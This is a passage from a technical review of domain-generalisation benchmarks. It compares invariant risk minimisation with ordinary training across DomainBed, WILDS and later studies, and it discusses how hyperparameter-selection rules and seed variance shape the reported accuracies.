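The averages near 52% under source validation combine accuracies of about 72%, 73% and 10% from models tested on three different domains. When the 90% domain is the test domain, colour is right in 80% and 10% of the examples in the two training domains, or 45% of the pool. When the 80% domain is the test domain, colour is right in half of the pool. Colour is of little or no use to a model trained on either pool, so ordinary training learns the digits and comes close to the 75% limit. Colour predicts the label well in training only when the 10% domain is the test domain, and all 14 methods then score between 9.8% and 10.5%.

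Averaging across domains also hides most of IRM's advantage. Under oracle selection, IRM leads ERM by almost 30 points in the 10% domain but by only 9.9 points on average, because it has nothing to correct in the other two. The average lead is statistically significant even with three repetitions (p ≈ 0.015). Under source validation, the lead is half a point, so IRM's benefit on its own standard test problem appears mainly when test data guide the choice of hyperparameters.

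Leave-one-domain-out validation does badly even where ordinary training has no difficulty. When the 90% domain is the test domain, one trial model trains on the 80% domain, learns the colour rule and scores 10% in the domain left out. The other trains on the 10% domain, learns the reversed colour rule and scores 20%. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% in both, so leave-one-domain-out validation favours settings or early checkpoints (saved states of the network) where training has barely begun. That would explain ERM's 50%. When the 10% domain is the test domain, both trial models do well by following colour, and ERM falls to 10%.

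IRM's figure of 23.1 ± 10.7% in that domain is consistent with two repetitions near 12% and one near 45%. Its average lead of 3.6 points over ERM comes from that one domain and is smaller than the lead's standard error.

### The gap on the other datasets

The next table gives mean accuracy on the remaining six datasets under source validation and oracle selection.

| Dataset | ERM, source | ERM, oracle | IRM, source | IRM, oracle |
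|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 53.0 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.3 | 33.9 | 28.0 |

Choosing hyperparameters with an oracle instead of source validation raises ERM's accuracy by 6.9 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on PACS, and changes it by less than half a point elsewhere. IRM gains less from the oracle on TerraIncognita and loses almost 6 points on DomainNet. An oracle can do worse than source validation because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited its access to test data by using only the last checkpoint of each run. Source validation can choose an earlier checkpoint, perhaps from before IRM's penalty took full effect.

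With oracle selection, IRM performs worse than ERM on all six datasets, so a bad selection rule cannot fully explain IRM's poor results in DomainBed. It explains the results on Colored MNIST, but on the photographs and drawings, the search over IRM's hyperparameters either produced no better models or produced them only at checkpoints the oracle could not select from.

The larger PACS search tried 100 hyperparameter combinations for ERM instead of 20. The extra combinations raised accuracy under oracle selection from 86.7% to 88.0%, but accuracy under source validation stayed at about 85%. The larger search therefore produced better models, but they were not selected when source validation was used.

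Source validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation. Average accuracy over all seven datasets was 66.6% with source validation and 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation for ERM, and 65.4% and 62.0% for IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz read the oracle's lead as a sign that better rules are possible, and did not conclude that source validation is the right one.

### Whether a method without a selection rule is complete

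Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain-generalisation method is incomplete without a way to choose its hyperparameters. Every selection rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. Source validation assumes that the two have similar distributions, and leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that training and test domains are drawn from one common distribution of domains. Choosing a reasonable assumption is the central problem of domain generalisation, so they wanted a method's inventors to make that choice rather than leave it to whoever runs the experiment.

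IRM assumes that some correlations in the training data will not hold at test time, but using source validation to select an IRM model assumes that they will.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) accepted oracle selection as a way to study an incomplete method, provided that researchers label the results as such and limit access to the test domain. *Fishr* (2021), which introduced the gradient-matching method of that name, prefers oracle results to those from source validation. It argues mainly that nobody would deploy a model without checking it on at least a few labelled examples from the new domain. The right penalty weight also depends on whether the changing correlations help or harm in that domain, which cannot be determined from the training data. *Moment Alignment* (2025) also calls oracle selection more realistic and puts those results first.

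The practical argument holds for a small labelled sample, but DomainBed's oracle uses a fifth of the test domain, which is about 4,700 images on Colored MNIST and 330 for the photographs in PACS. These samples are large enough to train on as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried a smaller oracle sample but abandoned it because the results varied too much. With 50 labelled images and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the best score among 20 models would depend a good deal on luck.

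*Fishr* also shows that source validation can miss an improvement. Its method estimates how much the gradients vary within each domain, and averaging this estimate over successive batches makes it less noisy. Under oracle selection, the averaging raised accuracy in the 10% domain from 34.0 ± 4.5% to 58.9 ± 3.7%. Under source validation, accuracy was 10.1% with and without it, so source validation cannot be used to rank invariant-learning methods on this dataset.

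### Selection rules designed for invariant learning

One remedy is to reserve a whole domain for validation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) applies this method to medical data. In its experiments with an artificial spurious feature, the feature's correlation with the label in the reserved domain lies between those in the training and test domains. On Colored MNIST, a model that classifies by digit would have higher validation accuracy than one that classifies by colour if colour predicted the label less than 75% of the time in the reserved domain. The method leaves one fewer domain for training, and the reserved domain must differ from the training domains in the way that matters at test time.

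In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead changed the validation data, using a three-step procedure that required no data from another domain.

1. Train a network to guess which domain an image came from, given the image and its class label. On Colored MNIST, the two training domains differ only in how colour relates to the label, so the network has to represent colour.
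2. For each validation image, find the validation image that is most similar in this representation but has the other label.
3. Add that image to the validation set.

A red image labelled 1 is thus paired with a red image labelled 0. If the matching were perfect, the colour rule would be correct on half of the balanced set, while the digit rule would still be correct on about 75%. The table shows accuracy in the 10% domain, with DomainBed's oracle results for comparison.

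| Method | Source validation | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 30.7 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 28.7 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 40.1 ± 5.2 | 67.6 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 3.3 |
| V-REx | 10.2 ± 0.0 | 49.9 ± 5.0 | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 4.0 |

Balancing only the validation set raises IRM's score by 30 points and V-REx's by 40, and both then beat ERM. This is good evidence that their hyperparameter searches had already produced useful models. But when Li and colleagues also balanced the training batches, ERM did as well as either method. The penalty therefore adds little when the spurious feature is known well enough to balance it.

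The gains were smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise beards and the spurious feature was hats. Balanced validation raised IRM's accuracy in the hardest domain from 20.4% to 47.4%, still below the 50% expected by chance with two classes. The approach also requires a correlation that differs between domains. The PACS domains differ in drawing style instead, and ERM with balanced training and validation scored 84.8% there, slightly below DomainBed's 85.5% for plain ERM.

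Other criteria add a measure of invariance to validation accuracy. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proposed one that measures how much each of the model's features varies between the training domains. On every dataset tried, the models it picked had higher average test accuracy than those picked by validation accuracy alone. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) considers data without domain labels, where an algorithm has to infer the groups, and reweights the validation set by those groups. Choosing the model with the lowest IRMv1 objective is risky, since in Kamath and colleagues' hundred runs it picked a model worse than one that outputs zero for every image.

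Source validation does not always fail in the 10% domain. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained its final layer against an adversary that searches for plausible test distributions on which the classifier does badly. Under source validation, with DomainBed's 20 hyperparameter combinations and three seeds, the method reached 76.0 ± 0.7% accuracy. This is above the 75% limit for a digit-only rule, but the difference could be chance.

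Source validation chose a model that does not rely on colour, although a colour-based one would have scored higher, presumably because the search produced no colour-based model. IRM's search range, by contrast, includes values of $\lambda$ so low that training is almost the same as ERM, and source validation selects those runs. Excluding these values would itself be a selection rule, and it would prevent IRM from falling back on ERM when the penalty does harm. The adversarial method loses some accuracy in this way on PACS, where it averaged 84.6%, about a point below ERM.

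### A rule frozen before its test

A selection rule that uses only training domains can still owe its success to test data if its developer adjusted it until it worked on the benchmark. To avoid this, Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on VLCS and Office-Home and finalised it before training any models on TerraIncognita and SVIRO. SVIRO contains synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models, with each car model treated as a domain. The study uses only ordinary training, so it tests hyperparameter selection in general, not IRM.

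For each test domain, Zaveri drew up the same 64 combinations of six hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Each run fine-tuned the last part of a pretrained ResNet-18 for 200 steps. The frozen rule first keeps the 16 combinations with the highest accuracy in source validation. Among these, it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$R=\text{mean}_e(A_e)-\text{SD}_e(A_e),$$

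where $A_e$ is the accuracy in training domain $e$ of a model trained on the other training domains, and the score is an average over three seeds. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises settings that work in some domains and fail in others. Zaveri then retrained the chosen combination, and the one that source validation alone would choose, with five seeds each.

The frozen rule gained an average of 0.097 percentage points over the 14 test domains, with the two datasets weighted equally (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960). It improved results in five domains and worsened them in nine. The average change was +0.444 points on TerraIncognita and −0.251 on SVIRO, and single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The chosen combination had a higher $R$ than its competitor in all 14 cases, but better scores on left-out training domains did not reliably carry over to new domains.

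The interval includes both gains and losses of more than half a point, so the study doesn't show that the two rules are equivalent. The extra work had no dependable benefit in this study, although it took 4,896 training runs in addition to the 2,688 for source validation. Zaveri later compared nine variants of the rule with source validation on all four datasets. None met Zaveri's criteria for pursuing a rule further, which included an average gain of at least 0.1 points and more wins than losses.

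An earlier experiment in the same paper also found no advantage over source validation. It scored each hyperparameter setting by the mean of its average and lowest accuracy over the left-out domains. Compared with source validation, the change was −0.12 points on PACS, with an interval that includes zero, and −0.34 on product reviews, with an interval entirely below zero.

These results may understate how much a better selection rule could help IRM. On the two development datasets, where Zaveri had measured test accuracy for all 64 combinations, source validation chose combinations that were on average within 0.9 points of the best, which left little room for improvement. But on Colored MNIST, choosing a model that predicts from colour instead of the digit lowers test accuracy by 65 points.

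### How selection magnifies small differences

A search reports only its winner, so a tiny change in validation accuracy can replace one model with a very different one. Suppose that models A and B have true validation accuracies that differ by $d$ points, and that chance adds independent errors with standard deviation $s$ to each measurement. The model with the lower true accuracy then wins with probability

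$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the models' test accuracies differ by $D$ points, the reported result has a standard deviation of $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over repeated searches.

If $d=0.2$ and $s=0.5$, the probability $p$ is 39%. This value of $s$ is roughly the sampling error of an accuracy of 95% measured on 1,500 images. If test accuracy is 50% for one model and 40% for the other, the reported result has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Random validation errors of half a point therefore produce a spread about ten times as large in the reported result, even though each model's test accuracy is fixed.

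ERM's results on TerraIncognita show the same effect in practice. The standard error over three repetitions is 1.8 points with source validation, but 0.3 with oracle selection from the same runs. Each search evidently contained a good model, but source validation selected it only some of the time. The spread was even larger with leave-one-domain-out validation on Rotated MNIST, normally the easiest dataset, where V-REx scored 74.0 ± 20.1% at one of the six angles. One of its three repetitions must have scored about 34%.

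Seeds can also change which of two settings looks better. In 11 of Zaveri's 14 comparisons, the frozen rule's choice won with some of the five seeds and lost with others. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can make the choice of a single model matter less.

A bad selection rule can also have a small spread, because the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is zero when a rule always picks the same model, even the wrong one. This is why IRM's standard error in the 10% domain of Colored MNIST is 0.3 under source validation, which picks a colour-based model every time. The standard error rises to 5.2 under balanced validation, which picks better models but not consistently. IRM is more exposed to this effect than ERM because the choice of $\lambda$ can make $D$ large.

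## Later benchmarks on other kinds of data

DomainBed's seven datasets all consist of images, and each model trains on only two to five domains. Its results could therefore depend on the type of data, the small number of domains or the choices of one research group. Later benchmarks varied all three. Their results mostly show that ordinary training is hard to beat, though some include clear gains for other methods. The two earliest large benchmarks tested IRM itself, while those from 2026 mainly show whether the pattern holds for newer methods.

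### Hospitals, wildlife cameras, molecules and text

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as a new hospital or a new camera location. Several have far more training domains than DomainBed's datasets: over 200 wildlife cameras, 5,008 authors of product reviews, and over 5,300 code repositories. The benchmark compares ERM with IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over at least three runs for the nine datasets with an IRM result. The tenth, which involves finding heads of wheat in photographs, has none because IRM does not carry over easily to object detection.

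| Dataset | Task and shift | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | Accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of molecules, new structures | Average precision | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
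| CivilComments | Toxic comments, demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images, later years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Amazon | Star ratings, new reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
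| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 0.2 |

Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

IRM scored lower than ERM on eight of the nine datasets. Assuming three runs per method, the deficits on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150 are statistically significant. The other four could be due to chance. On Camelyon17, for example, the gap was 6.1 points with a standard error of 6.0. Zhang and colleagues found IRMv1 slightly ahead of ERM on the same dataset, so it is unclear which method does better there.

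Poor model selection is a less convincing explanation for IRM's weak results here than on Colored MNIST. *WILDS* reserves additional domains for validation, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data, and uses them to choose the penalty weight and the stopping point. This rule favours models that transfer to new domains. For the benchmark's baseline methods, it gave test results at least as good as those from validation on the training domains, whereas in DomainBed training-domain validation had beaten leave-one-domain-out validation. *WILDS* suggests that the number of domains may explain the difference, because DomainBed has only a few and they can differ as much as cartoons and photographs.

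The largest deficits probably reflect the penalty weights tried more than the best that IRM could do. A search that included a weight close to zero, which makes IRM nearly the same as ordinary training, should not have lost 22 points on RxRx1. Having many small domains may also have made the penalty harder to estimate. Each of the 33 training batches in RxRx1 contains one sample for each of 1,139 treatments, and a training step can use only a few examples from any batch.

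The results give only weak evidence that IRM is less stable than ERM. IRM's standard deviation across runs is larger on six datasets, equal on two and smaller on CivilComments. The biggest contrast is on iWildCam, where the standard deviation is 4.9 for IRM and 1.3 for ERM, a variance ratio of about 14. With three runs per method, a ratio at least that extreme in either direction would occur about 13% of the time even if the true variances were equal. On OGB-MolPCBA, IRM performed far worse than ERM but had the same standard deviation, so a method can perform poorly without being less stable.

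CivilComments is the only dataset where IRM beat ERM, and the 10.3-point gap is too large to be explained by the seed. CORAL scored about the same as IRM, at 65.6 ± 1.3%, and GroupDRO scored higher, at 70.0 ± 2.0%. Unlike in the other tasks, every demographic group in the test data also appears in the training data. *WILDS* attributes the gains of IRM and CORAL to their training procedure, which sampled comments from the minority group more often. ERM was trained without this rebalancing, so the result does not show that the invariance penalty helped.

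### Progress over which baseline?

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reported that the field had made progress over ERM, which seems to contradict DomainBed. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. Their six datasets were Camelyon17, iWildCam and four collections of simple objects, such as coloured shapes and toys.

They controlled the shift by choosing how a second attribute, such as colour, relates to the label in training. In one setting the two are correlated, apart from a few added examples. In another, some values of the attribute are rare, and in a third they are missing. In the correlated version of Camelyon17, for example, either all the images from a given hospital show tumours or none do, except for the added examples.

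The largest and most frequent gains came from pretraining on ImageNet and from altering the training images, either with standard crops and colour changes or with a network that learns to change the attribute. Wiles and colleagues measured these gains against a plain ERM baseline that used neither method. DomainBed's ERM baseline already used both pretraining and random alterations on its photographs and drawings. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because much of what Wiles and colleagues counted as progress over ERM was already part of ERM in DomainBed.

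The study also tested five domain-generalisation methods, including IRM and CORAL. It concluded that they gave limited improvements and were rarely much better than standard image alterations. The most successful was DANN, which trains a network to produce features from which a second network cannot identify the domain. No method did best on every dataset and shift. Results also depended on the choice of label. The methods differed in accuracy when naming the shape of an object in an unseen colour, but all were almost perfect when naming the colour of an unseen shape.

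IRM's search combined three learning rates with penalty weights of only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, whereas DomainBed's weights went up to 100,000. A maximum of 10 may have kept IRM close to ordinary training, although the threshold of about 24.5 from the two-bit version of Colored MNIST does not transfer to other data or losses. The study is better evidence about weakly penalised IRM than about the strong penalties that caused problems elsewhere.

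Wiles and colleagues ran each of the 12 hyperparameter combinations with five seeds. For each seed, they chose the combination with the highest validation accuracy. The validation data usually came from the training distribution, but for unseen hospitals and camera locations it came from separate domains. Every seed used the same 12 candidates, but the chosen combination could differ between seeds, so the spread of a method's five results includes some variation from selection.

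*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) extended this kind of testing to tables of records, which are common in credit scoring and medical diagnosis but had received little attention in research on distribution shift. The two remedies that worked best for Wiles and colleagues, cropping images and pretraining on ImageNet, have no direct counterpart for a table of patients' ages and test results.

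IRM is still a standard baseline. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for recognising emotional states from phones and wearable devices, includes IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO in its benchmark, all on the same small network. The three other 2026 studies described below leave out IRM, although one includes V-REx.

### Video, sound and vibration

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight methods designed for data that combine several types of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets covering three tasks: recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging speakers' sentiment.

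Each method was tested on each dataset with the default hyperparameters and ten random combinations. The setting that performed best on validation data from the source domains was then retrained with two more seeds. Each result is the average of the three runs at that setting, so its spread doesn't include variation from the hyperparameter search.

They reported the spread and the rankings in detail for one dataset, in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. Each group serves once as the test domain. The table gives average accuracy with the standard deviation over three seeds, for models that use video and sound.

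| Method | Accuracy | Rank with seeds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95 ± 1.26 | 2, 2, 1 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 ± 1.13 | 1, 1, 2 |
| MBCD | 70.17 ± 0.95 | 3, 4, 3 |
| JAT | 69.75 ± 0.87 | 4, 6, 4 |
| CMRF | 69.35 ± 1.54 | 5, 3, 6 |
| ERM | 68.93 ± 1.59 | 6, 5, 7 |
| RNA-Net | 68.75 ± 1.71 | 7, 8, 8 |
| GMP | 68.72 ± 2.13 | 8, 7, 5 |
| NEL | 67.94 ± 1.80 | 9, 9, 9 |

MOOSA adds training tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing one signal from another. It beat ERM by 2.02 points, with a standard error of 1.17 calculated from the reported standard deviations. The p-value is about 0.16, so the difference is not statistically significant. Dong and colleagues described the difference as comparable to the variation between seeds and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains.

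However, the reported standard deviations may be too large. ERM's figure of 1.59 points is the average of its standard deviations in the three test domains (1.78, 1.71 and 1.29), and MOOSA's figure matches the same calculation within rounding. The standard deviation of the average accuracy would be that large only if accuracy rose and fell together in all three domains. If the domains varied independently, it would be 0.93 for ERM and 0.76 for MOOSA, and the p-value would fall to about 0.05.

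SimMMDG and MOOSA took the first two places with every seed, which suggests that the top of the ranking is not just noise. If each seed had ranked the nine methods at random, the same pair would have taken the first two places all three times with a probability of $1/36^2$, or less than 0.1%. The middle ranks changed, with GMP moving from eighth to fifth and CMRF from third to sixth. But all three runs of a method share one hyperparameter search, so the stable ranks show only that the chosen settings differ reliably. A new search might choose settings that rank differently.

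Gains over ERM are larger on other datasets in the benchmark, so calling all the gains marginal understates some of them. The motor data contain vibration and sound recordings under four operating conditions, each used once as the test domain. MOOSA averaged 78.23% and ERM 69.90%, and MOOSA led in all four conditions by 6.8 to 9.1 points. With three runs per method, a gap of 8.3 points would not be significant only if both methods had a standard deviation of about 3.7 points or more, which is higher than any method had in any domain of the action dataset. On recordings from unfamiliar kitchens, MBCD scored 64.87% with video and sound, 5.1 points above ERM.

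These gains do not carry over reliably to other tasks or networks. MBCD came last on the motor data, slightly below ERM. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and audio networks with transformers, a newer type of network, MOOSA fell below ERM on both action datasets. With transformers, JAT led on the dataset with humans, animals and cartoons, at 76.23 ± 1.32% against 74.73 ± 1.61% for ERM.

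Pretraining mattered more than any of the specialised methods on that dataset. A large version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, reached 91.08% without training on the source domains. On the kitchen recordings it reached 32.95%, far below ERM's 59.78%, so broad pretraining did not work for every shift either.

### Activity recognition from smartphones

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from phones' motion-sensor recordings. In the cross-dataset test, the model is tested on a dataset collected by other people under other conditions. In the cross-position test, the participants and devices stay the same, but the phone is worn on a different part of the body (shin, thigh, waist or upper arm).

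Napoli and Borin compared ERM with 12 other training objectives, including V-REx, on four types of network. They tried two learning rates for ERM and, for each alternative, up to five combinations of further hyperparameters at each rate. They ran every combination with three seeds, selected the one with the highest source-validation accuracy averaged over the seeds, and compared its test accuracy with ERM's. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this comparison, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and checks whether gains or losses predominate.

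In comparisons that changed only the training objective, no alternative was significantly better than ERM in either test, and several were significantly worse across datasets. The best alternative was ERM++, a refined form of ordinary training that includes weight averaging, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant.

The results over the whole search show how much V-REx depends on its hyperparameters. In the cross-dataset test, only 21.2% of its runs beat ERM, and on average they were 7.0 points worse, the largest loss of the 12 objectives. In the cross-position test, 52.1% of its runs beat ERM, but they were still 1.0 point worse on average. The losses must therefore have been larger than the gains, as would happen if a minority of settings failed badly. V-REx's penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 100,000, as in DomainBed, so the wide range may have caused similar problems on very different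 data.

Combinations of methods did beat ERM. Napoli and Borin crossed the 13 objectives with five ways of initialising the network and four versions of its architecture. The best combination in the cross-dataset test was ERM++ with DDG, an architectural change that lets the network adjust its filters to each input. It reached 70.5%, 2.9 points above plain ERM. In the cross-position test, ERM++ with DDG and pretraining on unlabelled recordings reached 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points. V-REx with the same two additions gained 4.2 points. Both gains were significant, but the V-REx penalty probably did not cause the improvement, since ERM++ did at least as well with the same additions.

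Napoli and Borin ranked the 259 combinations other than plain ERM by test accuracy, which exaggerates the winner's lead. That exaggeration can't explain the whole cross-position result, because 229 of the 259 had a higher average than plain ERM, compared with 49 in the cross-dataset test. But all of these comparisons share one baseline, so if plain ERM happened to do badly in the cross-position test, nearly every alternative would look good.

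The study also compared source validation with an oracle. Each run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the oracle chose the one with the best test accuracy. For the leading combinations that changed all three parts of the training, source validation achieved 53% of the oracle's gain over ERM across datasets and 26% across positions. Part of the oracle's advantage comes from taking the highest of 100 noisy test scores.

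### Feature scaling on the DomainBed datasets

Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, used four of DomainBed's datasets with a stricter statistical plan. Their method multiplies a network's features by a learned number for each training domain and adds several penalties to the loss. They compared the full method with ERM and four partial versions, each with four seeds per test domain. Across 16 test domains, this made 384 runs.

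The runs kept the hyperparameters fixed and used source validation only to choose the checkpoint. The seeds changed the data split, initial weights, order of examples and image alterations. Therefore, none of the variation between runs came from a hyperparameter search.

They set out to estimate the difference in accuracy averaged over only these four datasets, each with equal weight. They fixed this plan while revising the paper, after seeing the first results but before the additional runs finished, so it is not a full preregistration. The table gives accuracy for ERM, the full method and a control that uses the method's training procedure with fixed scales and no added penalties.

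| Condition | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.88 | 77.19 | 70.21 | 47.13 | 70.10 |
| Full method | 84.87 | 76.42 | 68.52 | 44.17 | 68.50 |
| Control | 84.22 | 75.38 | 70.05 | 44.14 | 68.45 |

Using four seeds and no hyperparameter search, another group got ERM scores within about one point of DomainBed's on three of the datasets. Their Office-Home score was 3.7 points higher, perhaps because the network started from different pretrained weights.

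The full method was 1.61 points worse than ERM on average, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 3.17 points worse. Gupta and Sethi nevertheless claimed no significant difference, because their main test instead considers all 16 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the four dataset differences. All four differences favour ERM, and only two of the 16 patterns are that one-sided, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Correcting for two planned comparisons doubles it to 0.25.

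These are the lowest values the test can give with four datasets, so no gap could have been significant, however large. With the same correction, the test would need at least seven datasets to reach the 5% level.

The control used none of the method's penalties but was still 1.66 points worse than ERM, about the same as the full method, which suggests a different cause for the deficit. Its training procedure processes each domain separately and passes images through the network six times per update, while ERM does so once. This changes the running averages that the network uses to standardise its features. An implementation detail like this can lower accuracy by as much as the differences that benchmarks are meant to measure, and adding seeds would not remove the effect.

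Gupta and Sethi also established that two versions of their method were practically equivalent, a claim that DomainBed's data could not support for IRM and ERM. The version with a separate learned scale for each domain scored 0.13 points lower than the version with one shared scale. The 90% interval ran from −0.43 to +0.17, well within their limit of one point either way. When they used the final checkpoint instead of the selected one, the interval extended to −1.13, and they could no longer establish equivalence. Both versions lacked the penalty on differences between the scales, and a programming error had disabled another intended penalty in both, so the finding applies only to the method as they ran it.

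### Where the benchmarks agree

The table puts DomainBed and the later benchmarks side by side. Accuracies come from different tasks and are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Selection rule | Repetitions | ERM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, images | Source validation | 3, with search redrawn | 66.6 | IRM 65.4 |
| *WILDS*, new cameras | Separate validation domains | At least 3, apparently after one search | 31.0 ± 1.3 | IRM 15.1 ± 4.9 |
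| Wiles and colleagues, images | Mostly source validation | 5, with selection repeated from a fixed list | Plain network | Limited gains for IRM and similar methods |
| Dong and colleagues, video and sound | Source validation | 3, at one chosen setting | 68.93 ± 1.59 | MOOSA 70.95 ± 1.26 |
| Napoli and Borin, phones across datasets | Source validation | 3, at every setting | 67.7 | Best other objective +0.8 |
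| Gupta and Sethi, images | Source validation, checkpoint only | 4, with fixed hyperparameters | 70.1 | Feature scaling 68.5 |

No benchmark here shows a dependable gain from an invariance penalty alone. When a method clearly beat ERM, something else had usually changed too: the sampling of minority groups in CivilComments, pretraining and image alterations in the study by Wiles and colleagues, or the network architecture in the smartphone study. The motor data give the clearest support for a specialised method, but that method, MOOSA, is not an invariance penalty like IRM. These results do not settle whether IRM would help on data chosen to suit its assumptions, because some of the benchmarks may contain the wrong kind of shift.

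None of the studies reports how much of the total variation comes from the seed and how much from tuning. Gupta and Sethi measured variation between seeds at fixed hyperparameters, and Dong and colleagues did the same after their search. Neither group repeated a search, and DomainBed's published errors combine variation from both sources.

Two of the experiments nevertheless produced the data for separating them. Wiles and colleagues ran five seeds at each of IRM's 12 settings, and Napoli and Borin ran three at each of up to ten settings for V-REx. If $k$ is the number of seeds per setting, $s^2$ the average variance between seeds, and $V$ the variance of the settings' mean accuracies, then the variance due to the hyperparameters is approximately

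$$V-\frac{s^2}{k}.$$

The subtraction is needed because chance differences between seeds make the settings' means vary even when the hyperparameters have no effect. With $k=5$, a seed standard deviation of 3 points and a standard deviation of 6 points between the means, the hyperparameters account for a variance of $36-9/5=34.2$, or a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. Using all 12 of IRM's settings would also give 48 degrees of freedom for estimating the average seed variance, compared with four from five reruns of a single setting.

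## Studies of whether the test datasets can show a benefit from invariance

An invariance penalty can raise test accuracy only if the features it suppresses reduce accuracy in the test domain. In Colored MNIST, if colour disagrees with the label in a fraction $b$ of the test examples, a rule that uses only colour has accuracy $1-b$. A rule that uses only the digit has 75% accuracy in every domain, so it does better only if $b$ is above 0.25. This holds in the usual test domain, where $b=0.9$, but not in either training domain.

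The main objection to the benchmarks that found no gain from IRM is that their test data might not show a benefit from invariance even if IRM worked as intended. If the correlations in the training domains still hold well enough in the test domain, ordinary training is already close to the best strategy, and a perfectly invariant model would score lower.

### New kinds of input and changed correlations

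In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) measured which kind of shift the common datasets contain. In a diversity shift, the test data contain kinds of input that the training data lack, such as sketches when all the training images are photographs. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in the training and test data, but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction.

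Let $z$ be a value of the features that do not determine the label, with probability density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test. The two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

$S$ contains the values that occur only in training or only at test, and $T$ contains those that occur in both. Each measure lies between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red and half green in every domain, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is zero. If colour disagrees with the label at rate $a$ in training and $b$ at test, $D_{\text{cor}}$ equals $|a-b|$.

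$z$ is unknown for most datasets, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether an image and its label came from the training or the test data, then estimated both shifts from the features it learned. They checked the method on Colored MNIST with a single training domain and $a=0.1$. For $b=0.9$, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The estimates are somewhat low but in the right order.

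PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) have mainly correlation shift. The type of shift is not always visible in the images, since ImageNet and its variant ImageNet-V2 look alike but the estimate showed a correlation shift between them. According to Dong and colleagues, the later collection NICO++ also showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

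Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods on these seven datasets. They followed DomainBed's search protocol, including the three repetitions. The table gives accuracy with standard errors.

| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
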